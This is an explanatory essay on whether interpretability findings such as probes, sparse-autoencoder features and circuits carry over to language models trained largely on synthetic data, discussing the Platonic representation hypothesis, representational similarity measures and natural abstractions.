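# Whether shared representations make interpretability findings transfer to models trained on synthetic data

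## What would have to carry over, and what synthetic data are

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work inside, including which properties of a text a language model tracks and how it uses them to predict the next word. Most findings come from models trained mainly on text people wrote. Developers now add large amounts of synthetic data, which is text produced by models, and a few small models learn only from it. It is an open question whether the findings will hold for such models. Some researchers expect that they will, because capable networks seem to converge on similar internal representations whatever their training data. Others expect a model to converge on a representation of whatever process wrote its data. They also worry about several rounds of training on machine text, which can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy, and might move a model's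 concepts away from ones people can understand.

Suppose a researcher studying a model trained on web text finds a pattern in its internal activity that is strong on "good luck", "get well soon" and "safe travels" and nearly absent elsewhere. The researcher labels it "good wishes". The developer then trains a successor, mostly on text generated by other models. Does the label still hold in the successor?

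There is some reason for doubt about the phrase "Good luck!" The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write 259 million programming exercises (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). About 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team removed the sign-off. Otherwise, training on the exercises would have shown a model the phrase some 190 million times as the last line of an exercise, and the old pattern might have come to track the end of a coding task more than goodwill.

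### Representations, features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A language model cuts text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. This list is the model's *representation* of the token in its context. The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* has 36 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers, so it computes 36 lists for the word "luck" in "good luck tomorrow". Each list also depends on the preceding word, "good".

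A *feature* is a direction or pattern in those numbers that tracks one property of the input. If $h$ is a representation and $w$ is a fixed direction with the same number of entries, the feature's strength is the dot product $w \cdot h$. For the good-wishes feature, it is high on "get well soon" and near zero on "drain the pasta".

The simplest way to look for a feature is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect a thousand sentences, label the ones that contain a good wish, and fit $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. A probe only finds properties the researcher thought to look for. If it succeeds, it shows that the property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

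A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no such list in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, usually many more than there are numbers in $h$, and rewrites each representation as a combination of a few of them:

$$h \approx \hat{h} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \text{ most } z_j = 0.$$

In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active entries. On "good luck with the chemistry exam", three entries might be active, one for good wishes, one for chemistry and one for school tests. After training, a person or, quite often, another language model reads the texts on which an entry is strongest and proposes a label. The label is therefore a guess that fits those texts, which normally resemble the old model's training data.

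A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together compute a particular behaviour. Suppose a story has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and now reaches "Ms" again. One component has already added information about the preceding token to each token's representation. A second component uses this information to find the token that followed "Ms" last time, and raises the probability of "Okafor". Researchers test this kind of explanation by disabling either component, which should stop the model from completing the name.

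### Four things that might transfer

"Will the finding transfer?" can mean four different things here, and the answers can come apart.

The *method* transfers if an SAE trained afresh on the successor again rebuilds that model's representations from a few entries that people can name. The new entries need not resemble the old ones, so the researcher has to catalogue them again.

A much stronger requirement is that the *dictionary* transfers, meaning that the old SAE reconstructs the successor's representations with little error and no retraining. This often fails because the two models' representations differ in size. The 7B and 32B models in *K2-Horizon* learned from the same corpus, but their representations have 4,096 and 5,120 numbers respectively, so an SAE from one cannot take the other's activations as input without first fitting a translation between them. Even when the widths match,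 the dictionary may not transfer, because two networks that start from different random weights can store the same information along different directions.

The *label* transfers if the matching feature in the successor still means the same thing. Researchers commonly match features by running both models on the same texts and pairing those whose strengths rise and fall together. On everyday web sentences, the good-wishes feature might closely match one in the successor. If the successor's feature also fires at the end of every coding exercise, the old label is wrong even though the match is real, and a researcher who compared the models only on web sentences would not notice.

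The *circuit* transfers if the same computation still produces the behaviour. Two models may both close an email with "good luck on Friday", one because it represents that the recipient has an interview and the other because it has learned that messages in this format end this way. Their outputs match, and many of their features may too, even though they compute the ending differently.

Evidence for one of these need not support another. Suppose every representation inside a network were rotated and the weights adjusted so that each component undid the rotation before reading its input. The network would compute exactly what it did before, so its circuits would be unchanged and every label would still apply once the features were matched, but the old dictionary would be useless. Conversely, a dictionary could reconstruct the successor's activations almost perfectly even though several of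 its entries had changed their meaning.

How much has to carry over depends on the task. A developer who monitors a deployed model with a probe built on last year's model needs both the direction and its label to still hold. A laboratory that studies every new model from scratch needs only the method to carry over, but it must label everything again.

### Kinds of synthetic data

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) defines synthetic data as training or evaluation samples that large language models generate. Only the training samples matter here, and a lot depends on the *generator*, the whole process that produces them: the model, its prompts, its sampling settings and any filter.

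Much of the synthetic text in current use is *rephrased*, meaning that a model has turned a document people wrote into, for instance, question-and-answer pairs or a textbook passage. *BeyondWeb* (2025) contrasts this with prompting a large model to create knowledge from nothing, and notes that small models are enough for rephrasing. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five rephrasing prompts to decent but not top-quality pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. The human page serves as an *anchor*, something that ties the synthetic text to people or to the world. The content comes largely from the page and the wording from the model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) has a useful design for separating content from wording. One 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral wrote both rephrasings and synthetic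 textbooks from the same pool of web pages, and the experimenters trained models on each type alone and in mixtures with one third or two thirds natural text.

*Distilled* text comes from a stronger model, the teacher, and is used to train another, the student. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the teacher is the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, which produced question-answer pairs and long records of agents working through coding tasks. Distilled text can contain things that hardly exist on the web. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus whose reasoning passages use a private shorthand, with arrows for inference, filled and open circles for certainty and doubt, and made-up readings of how unsure the model is at each decision. The models' vocabulary has about 50 entries reserved for this notation.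 A dictionary from a web-trained model has had no chance to learn features for it.

A model can also be trained on its own output. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this on a small scale. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then trained it further on examples generated by a second copy of the same model. They expected this to strengthen a known bad shortcut, which is to answer "follows" whenever all the words of one sentence appear in the other. Examples that fit the shortcut made up 3.9% of the "follows" examples in the machine-written set, against 1.6% in the human-written one, but the classifier's reliance on the shortcut did not grow consistently. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study covered only one round of training on one narrow task, and it measured only behaviour.

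Finally, a developer can keep only output that a *checker* accepts. The K2 Team had GPT-OSS-120B write texts under mechanical constraints, such as using the letter z exactly 32 times, and kept a response only when a program confirmed every constraint. This left 44 billion tokens, under half a percent of the team's synthetic text. The team deliberately left most of the rest unchecked. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code, reasoning that a long solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and that strict filtering would reduce variety. Counting the letter z also constrains only the form of a text, so its meaning still comes from the generator.

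In practice, the kinds of synthetic data overlap. The K2 Team's corpus includes 1.5 trillion tokens of debates, interviews and tutoring dialogues, which GPT-OSS-120B created by rewriting mathematical reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. This is rephrasing, but a model also wrote the original text.

### How much of it open models use

Several developers have published how much training data they used. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a 400-billion-parameter model.

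| Source | Corpus | Synthetic part | Models that wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 36 trillion tokens | "trillions" | three kinds of Qwen2.5 model |
| Sirovatka and colleagues | 20 trillion prepared, 17 trillion used | over 8 trillion, of which about 6.5 trillion rephrased web text | none named in the data section |
| *K2-Horizon* | 22 trillion | about 10 trillion | GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B in the team's own pipelines |
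| *It's All Training* | almost 80 billion | all of it, seeded from 58,698 Wikipedia articles | smaller models tuned on a frontier model's output |

So the largest of these corpora still mix synthetic and non-synthetic data. The fully synthetic one is hundreds of times smaller, and the models trained on it range from 56 million to 13 billion parameters.

Other published figures are harder to use because they don't separate human text from synthetic text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, but these shares include both filtered human pages and synthetic ones. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets, which also mix the two.

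Taken together, the reports also show a chain of models training on text from earlier models. Qwen2.5 models wrote part of the training text for Qwen3, and a Qwen3 model rephrased text for a recent Nemotron web dataset. Motif 3 and K2-Horizon both trained on that dataset. Successive rounds of training on machine text are already common, with plenty of human text mixed in at each step. Models from different developers on different continents also share a good part of their synthetic training data.

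*It's All Training* notes that many frontier laboratories build synthetic datasets for their own use and that none of these is public, so outsiders cannot say whether any leading closed model is already trained mostly on synthetic text. Training data can also be undisclosed for models with open weights. Moonshot AI, for example, lets anyone download Kimi K2.6 but has not disclosed what it was trained on.

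### Measuring how similar two models are

Two models may use lists of different lengths and represent the same feature with different directions, so comparing their representations number by number is pointless. The usual measures run both models on the same $n$ texts and compare how the texts' representations are arranged in each model.

The *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score* looks at neighbours. For text $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ other texts whose representations lie closest to it in model A, and $N_B(i)$ the same in model B. The score is the average overlap:

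$$m_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_A(i) \cap N_B(i) \rvert}{k}.$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that each model represents a text by a single number and that $k = 2$. The numbers below are invented. The second model has seen "good luck" mainly under coding exercises.

| Text | Position in A (web) | Position in B (synthetic) | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Overlap |
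|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: "get well soon" | 0 | 0 | T, G | T, G | 1 |
| T: "safe travels" | 1 | 1 | W, G | W, G | 1 |
| G: "good luck" | 3 | 7 | T, W | S, R | 0 |
| S: "sort this list" | 8 | 8 | R, G | G, R | 1 |
| R: "reverse this string" | 10 | 10 | S, G | S, G | 1 |

The score is $(1+1+0+1+1)/5 = 0.8$. The average is high because four of the texts keep all their neighbours, but "Good luck" keeps none, and that is the change that would invalidate the researcher's label. The score also needs a baseline, since neighbours drawn at random would overlap by $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 here and about 0.01 with a thousand texts and $k = 10$.

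*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all pairs of texts at once. Stack the representations from model A as the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from model B as the rows of $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. In the linear version,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is high when pairs of texts that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's representations leaves it unchanged. For the five texts above it comes to $71.6^2 / (77.2 \times 78.8) \approx 0.84$, so CKA is no more sensitive to the fate of "good luck" than the neighbour score is.

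*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use what another has computed. The experimenter runs a text through the first $l$ layers of model A, passes the result through a simple trained map, and feeds it into model B above layer $m$:

$$\text{stitched}(x) = B_{>m}\big(M \, A_{\le l}(x) + c\big).$$

Both networks stay frozen, and training adjusts only $M$ and $c$. If the stitched model predicts text nearly as well as B alone, A's early layers supply the information B's later layers need, in a form that a linear map can translate. The map has to stay simple, because a flexible one could do the missing computation itself. Stitching is also difficult between language models that split text into different tokens, because they have no token positions in common. The smallest SYNTH model, for example, has its own vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, learned from the synthetic corpus.

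The idea extends beyond text. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven models that predict how atoms interact. Although the models differed in design and training data, the researchers mapped all seven into one shared space and stitched parts of their representations together.

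## The Platonic representation hypothesis as a reason to expect transfer

The best-known argument for transfer relies on similarity measures like these. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier comparisons between networks, adds new ones, and concludes that networks with different designs, objectives and data increasingly represent the same inputs in similar ways. It proposes that they "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and have to work out what casts them. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog is running on the beach" are two shadows, or projections, of the same event.

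"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses "a statistical model of reality" to mean the joint distribution of events in the world, or how often things happen and which tend to happen together. A network trained only on text and one trained only on photographs could both learn that dogs often appear with leads and beaches with waves. On this view, larger models trained on more data and more varied tasks capture more of the distribution, and so become more alike.

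The Platonic representation hypothesis claims that strong models resemble each other and that they do so because they all reflect the world. To apply interpretability findings to a new model, a researcher only needs it to agree with the old one, but the second claim gives a reason to expect that agreement even when the training text changes, because the world stays the same whoever writes about it. If models agreed only because they were trained on the same human text, there would be no reason to expect them to agree after the text changed.

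### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They ran each one on 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365 and computed mutual k-nearest-neighbour scores ($k = 10$) between models. They also tested how useful each model's representations were for 19 image-classification tasks. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied much more.

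According to the paper's appendix, nine of the 78 models were trained on synthetic image collections, and another 47 on a set of collections described as "realistic and synthetic". But the published comparison sorts the models by ability, not by training data, so it doesn't show whether any model trained on synthetic images was among the strong models with similar representations.

The more striking experiment compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The vision models received the images and the language models received the captions. Each pair of models was scored on how often images that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model, using the pair of layers that matched best. The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models,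 even though most of the vision models had never learned from text.

The scores reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the overlap is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. They also reported that centred kernel alignment, which uses all pairs of inputs, had shown only a very weak trend, so the similarity they found is mostly local. They preferred the neighbour score partly because they did not think the similarity between a model's representations of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, was critical.

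Larger and recalibrated tests have since cast doubt on parts of this result, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Across 21 models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.66 on detailed human captions and 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. Similarity to the vision model did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical word problems. This is a limitation here because much synthetic text is mathematics and code, where agreement with a vision model is probably not a good guide.

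The figure of 0.16 looks less discouraging beside other results from the same study. On the Wikipedia captions, a language model and a vision model reached 0.143 at best, while two language models reached about 0.5. The higher figure is more relevant to an interpretability researcher comparing two language models, although it may partly reflect training data the two models share.

### Three proposed causes, and whether they survive a change of author

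Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. They state all three without reference to who wrote the text, so each should be checked to see whether it still holds when a machine wrote it.

One reason to expect models' representations to converge is the number of tasks they are trained on. Every training example and every objective constrains the representation, and fewer representations can satisfy a thousand constraints than ten, so models that have to do many things have less room to differ. A large synthetic corpus still includes many tasks, since predicting the next word of a proof, a tutoring session and a Python program requires quite different knowledge.

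Training on synthetic data changes where the constraints on a model come from. Huh and colleagues argue that with more data a model goes from fitting its dataset to fitting reality, which is true if the dataset is a sample of reality. With machine-generated text, more data brings the model closer to fitting the generator's output. When GPT-OSS-120B ended a programming exercise with "Good luck!", a student model had to predict that phrase even though it corresponded to nothing in the world. Rephrasing also adds fewer constraints than the token count suggests, because ten versions of a page about glaciers mostly cover the same facts.

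Researchers have begun to test the many-tasks cause under controlled conditions, and a shared task alone does not seem to be enough to make representations converge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments. The networks had the same objective and design, but each received its input from a different frozen vision network. The predictors' representations generally grew more similar during training when the vision network was a transformer, but stayed dissimilar when it was a ResNet, an older convolutional design. The ResNet version was also the worst at planning in four of the five environments, so it may be another weak model with its own distinct representations, or the input network may matter however good the training is.

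Another proposed cause of convergence is capacity. If some representation is best for a given objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may learn different substitutes. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, so they should converge on it. This applies to synthetic text too, but the best representation for next-word prediction is whatever gives the correct probabilities for the training corpus. If human text and machine text have different best representations, greater capacity will lead models trained on them to different representations, and might even make those models less alike than small models that learned only what the corpora have in common.

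The last is a bias toward simplicity. A network with billions of parameters could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but in practice networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks. It doesn't depend on humans having written the data either. But the simplest fit to machine text may be simpler than the simplest fit to human text. For instance, a model can predict the "good luck" after a coding exercise without representing that anyone is facing an exam.

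Capacity and simplicity are good reasons to expect two large models trained on the same synthetic corpus to resemble each other. But they give no reason to expect either model to resemble one trained on human text unless training on both kinds of text favors the same solution.

### Why images and text could lead to the same representation

Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for an idealised case shows fairly precisely what "the same solution" requires. Suppose the world is a sequence of discrete events. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that events $a$ and $b$ occur close together in time, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ their separate probabilities. An observation, such as a picture or a sentence, is a fixed one-to-one function of an event, so each event has exactly one picture, which no other event shares.

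The learner in the argument is *contrastive*. During training it receives pairs of observations, some from events that occurred close together and some that the experimenter drew independently, and it has to tell which kind each pair is. Its score for a pair is the inner product of the two representations, $\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle$. If a share $p$ of the pairs are genuine, the best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that a pair is genuine:

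$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}_{K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b)} + c.$$

The term $K_{\mathrm{PMI}}$ is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two events. It is zero when they are independent and positive when they occur together more often than by chance. The constant $c$ depends only on $p$. A table of numbers can't always be written as inner products, so the argument also needs a condition on how smoothly the probabilities vary.

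Now let one learner see only pictures $x$ and another only sentences $y$. Since each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do the sentences. Both learners therefore arrive at the same table:

$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b) \rangle - c_X = K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b) \rangle - c_Y.$$

Suppose exams have probability 0.1, good-luck wishes 0.05, and the two together 0.02. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.005. The actual probability is 4 times that, so their pointwise mutual information is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. A learner trained on photographs of exam halls and greeting cards and a learner trained only on text about them would both arrive at 1.39 plus a constant.

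If this were true, all distances between representations in the picture model would equal those in the text model, because the constant cancels when one computes a distance. One set of representations would then be a copy of the other, apart from a rotation, a shift and possibly a mirror reflection. A researcher could estimate that transformation from some matched examples and use it to carry a probe or a whole SAE dictionary from one model to the other, although the models' circuits could still differ.

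Huh and colleagues checked the idea on colours. They counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, computed the pointwise mutual information, and placed pairs with high values close together. They then arranged 20 colour words by their distances in language models. Both layouts roughly matched how people perceive colour similarity.

Language models learn to predict the next token instead of training on this contrastive task, and two later papers examine what difference that makes. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn matching representations for two inputs that the designer has paired. They prove, again for an idealised world, that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation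 up to a rotation, provided that the pairs relate the same states of the world. Two captions written by different people for the same photograph make a good pair because they share little besides the scene.

Next-token prediction has a similar form, but its pairs are the beginning of a document and its continuation. These share a scene, but also an author's vocabulary and style, so representing the style also helps the model predict the continuation. Balestriero and LeCun tested this with three versions of a 109-million-parameter text encoder trained on the texts of 940 million web images. The version trained with good pairs reached a neighbour score of 0.184 with a vision model, compared with 0.111 for next-token prediction on the same texts and 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. If this account is right, the language models that interpretability researchers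 study converge slowly on a representation of the world, and part of what they learn is the vocabulary and style of the people who wrote their training text.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, are more encouraging about next-token prediction. They built pairs of artificial languages in which a hidden tree of choices produces each sentence. Both languages in a pair use the same rules for the upper levels of the tree, which stand for meaning, but different rules for the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and local grammar. They trained a separate transformer on each language and compared how the two models represented translations of the same sentences. The representations were most similar in the middle layers, and more similar when the languages shared rules at more levels of the tree.

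Models share representations because the best way to predict the next word is to work upward from the words so far to the hidden choices that produced them, and then back down to a word. The shared part is in the middle of the network. Models recover the upper levels of these choices only after seeing enough data, which would explain why better models are more alike.

### The case for generated text as one more projection

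Put together, these results make a decent case that synthetic data will not matter much. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. A capable teacher has learned, from human text, which things in the world go together.
2. The text it generates reflects what it has learned.
3. A large student with enough of this text, on enough subjects, will learn the same thing.
4. The student's representations will therefore match those of a model trained on human text, and findings about one will hold for the other.

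Generated text can count as a view of the world even though its generator has no direct experience of it. Human text is often second-hand too. Most people who have written about the moons of Jupiter have never looked at them, but their pages still carry information about the moons. Huh and colleagues' picture of the hypothesis allows for this, since it includes projections made from other projections, such as a caption written from a photograph. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the paper, later described language, images and sound as "different shadows on the wall", according to MIT EECS's *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*. By that analogy, generated text would be a shadow of a shadow, and it can still preserve the world's structure.

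There is some direct support for this. Huh and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others, who had language models write code that draws images and then trained vision networks on the drawings alone. The networks learned decent representations of real photographs, although every training image had come out of a model of text. The theory of Doshi and colleagues also fits well. Web pages and machine-written textbooks could be treated as two languages with the same upper levels and different lower ones, in which case the middle layers of the two models should agree and only the surface should differ. (In their experiment, however, the upper rules were identical by construction. For synthetic text, that is the thing one would need to show.)

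Machine text might even be the better projection. For the same 50 million web images, Balestriero and LeCun trained small text encoders on either alt-text, the short description a website attaches to an image, or captions written by LLaVA, a model that takes images as input. With the same training method, the encoder trained on captions ended up closer to a vision model than the one trained on alt-text, at least by neighbour score (0.092 versus 0.056). Alt-text is full of brand names and search terms, while the captions describe what is in the picture.

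But the captioner had seen the images. In a second comparison, on about 2 million images, a language model that could not see them paraphrased each alt-text. An encoder trained to match each alt-text with its paraphrase scored 0.060, hardly better than the 0.055 for an encoder trained on the alt-text alone. Replacing the paraphrases with LLaVA's captions raised the score to 0.107. The paraphrases helped more on a test of finding the right caption for a photograph, raising accuracy from 18% to 23%.

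These results suggest that most of the gain came from the anchor. LLaVA's captions contained information about the scenes that the alt-text lacked, while the paraphrases could only restate the alt-text. Rephrased web text is closer to the paraphrases. However, LLaVA processes images with a network that was itself trained on pairs of images and captions, so some of the agreement with vision models may have come from that network.

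### What the data would have to be like

Huh and colleagues expect models to become more accurate with scale only if future training data are a "sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements", which they say may not happen. Step 3 of the argument above depends on the data being both lossless and diverse enough.

"Lossless" refers to the derivation's assumption that observations correspond one-to-one with events. Generated text breaks that assumption if it describes different events in the same words, or describes events that never happened. Text that satisfies the assumption can still change how often things are mentioned together. Suppose a generator mentions exams and good-luck wishes as often as before, but puts them together half as often. The ratio in the earlier example falls from 4 to 2 and the pointwise mutual information from 1.39 to 0.69, so the student would learn a different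 geometry even though every sentence is still true and still belongs to exactly one event.

Leaving out a whole subject does less harm. If a generator never writes about sport, and sport never occurred alongside the remaining subjects, all the remaining probabilities grow by the same factor. Every pointwise mutual information value then shifts by the same constant, and the distances between representations don't change. In this idealised setting, a fact-checker would catch neither this change nor the harmful kind, because neither involves a false statement.

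Real observations always lose some information, so Huh and colleagues offer a weaker version of the hypothesis for them: two models' representations should agree only up to a limit, which depends on how much information their inputs share and on the models' capacity. They tested this by having a language model shorten detailed captions, and found that language and vision models' representations were less similar when the captions were shorter. The information a generator loses when it writes a corpus therefore limits how well findings can transfer.

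*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) treats a caption as a noisy observation of a scene and separates the noise from real disagreement between models. Averaging the representations of several captions removes the quirks of each one and raises the measured similarity. But if all the annotators tend to leave out the same thing, averaging can't bring it back, and the method counts their shared habit as part of the scene. The same reasoning suggests that training on more of a teacher's text can get a student past the teacher's random mistakes, but that even trillions of tokens from one teacher would only make its consistent habits clearer.

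The many-tasks argument depends on training diverse enough to cover many tasks. Huh and colleagues exempt special-purpose systems, which may do better with shortcuts or with representations "detached from reality". A model trained only on coding exercises could be one of these systems. SYNTH is harder to classify because it aims at general ability but was built from a fairly small set of Wikipedia articles. Its private notation also fits the hypothesis poorly, because the invented readings of uncertainty do not record any event that a model trained on human text could have learned about.

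Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that the evidence is also compatible with a more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, which need not be reality itself. The two readings lead to similar expectations for photographs and human captions, because the world is a large part of what generates both. They can lead to different expectations for synthetic text, because the structure that generates it includes the teacher, the prompts and the filter.

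Similarity scores alone can't show which reading is right. Landau and Keren borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses in bad light. The correlation doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Similarly, the good-wishes feature could match across two models on every text in the comparison, and the researcher would still have to find out what the successor uses it for.

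## Natural abstractions as a reason to expect transfer

The Platonic representation hypothesis is about whole representations, while an interpretability finding usually concerns a single concept, such as good wishes. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect individual concepts to transfer. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which starts by observing that most details of an object don't affect anything far away. A metal gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but an engineer needs only the gear's angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. Likewise, when balls bounce around in a box, chaos soon erases almost all information about where each one started. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box still help with prediction.

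Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* means most physical systems have summaries like these, with far fewer dimensions than the systems. *Human-compatibility* means these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* means a wide variety of learners will find and use roughly the same summaries. If all three hold, a model that learns about trees from machine-written text should form much the same concept of a tree as a model trained on human text.

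Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims to test in the real world, and hopes to prove theorems about convergence. The theorem described below therefore supports only the convergence part of the hypothesis. It would still be true if the world had no useful summaries, or if its summaries were quite different from people's concepts.

In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a defender adds that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who have one will not have slightly different versions of it. This would explain how people can learn a new word from a few examples. It would also help interpretability researchers, because a feature in a new model would usually have either its old meaning or a clearly different one.

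### When one model's concept must exist in another

Suppose Alice and Bob would accept the same odds on any bet about a series of numbers. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. Nothing inside Bob's network need correspond to the die's bias, since very different internal variables can produce the same predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies the conditions under which Alice can be sure that something in the network does correspond to the bias.

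A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what Alice and Bob observe. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \text{ for some functions } f_1, f_2$$

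Mediation means that once $\Lambda$ is known, looking at one part reveals nothing more about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the container, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one corner reveal almost nothing about those in another.

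The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is then a function of every mediating latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

A short proof shows that naturalness is enough. Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation. But Alice's latent can still be worked out from either of them, and both must give the same answer. If that answer could still be "hot" or "cold" with equal probability, the two independent parts would disagree half the time, but they must always agree. So each value of Bob's latent leaves only one possible value for Alice's, which makes Alice's latent a function of Bob's.

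Naturalness is also necessary. Bob's latent could store all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$, since either choice trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once Bob's latent is known, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after someone has seen only one part, both in bits. Then

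$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's.

This guarantee covers only what information a representation contains, and most interpretability tools need more than that. If Bob's network stores the raw text, the temperature can be computed from it, but perhaps only as a complicated function of thousands of numbers, which no linear probe would find. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions, without proof, for expecting something more explicit. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that can pass only a little information from one stage to the next will tend to pass the latent. The latent can also be recovered from any part of the input, which suits a system that can't rely on every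 part being present.

### Two runs of one coin

A bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads 30% and 70% of the time. Someone draws a coin, flips it 1,000 times, and then flips the same coin another 1,000 times. (The bag and its percentages are invented.)

The kind of coin satisfies mediation, because flips of a known coin are independent. It also satisfies redundancy almost exactly. Each run should contain about 300 or 700 heads, give or take 15 or so, so either run alone almost certainly reveals the kind of coin. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent that carries one bit, and any model that fully explains why the two runs resemble each other must contain that bit. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die in much the same way, as both the smallest summary of everything one run of 1,000 rolls reveals about another and the largest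 piece of information that each run reveals separately.

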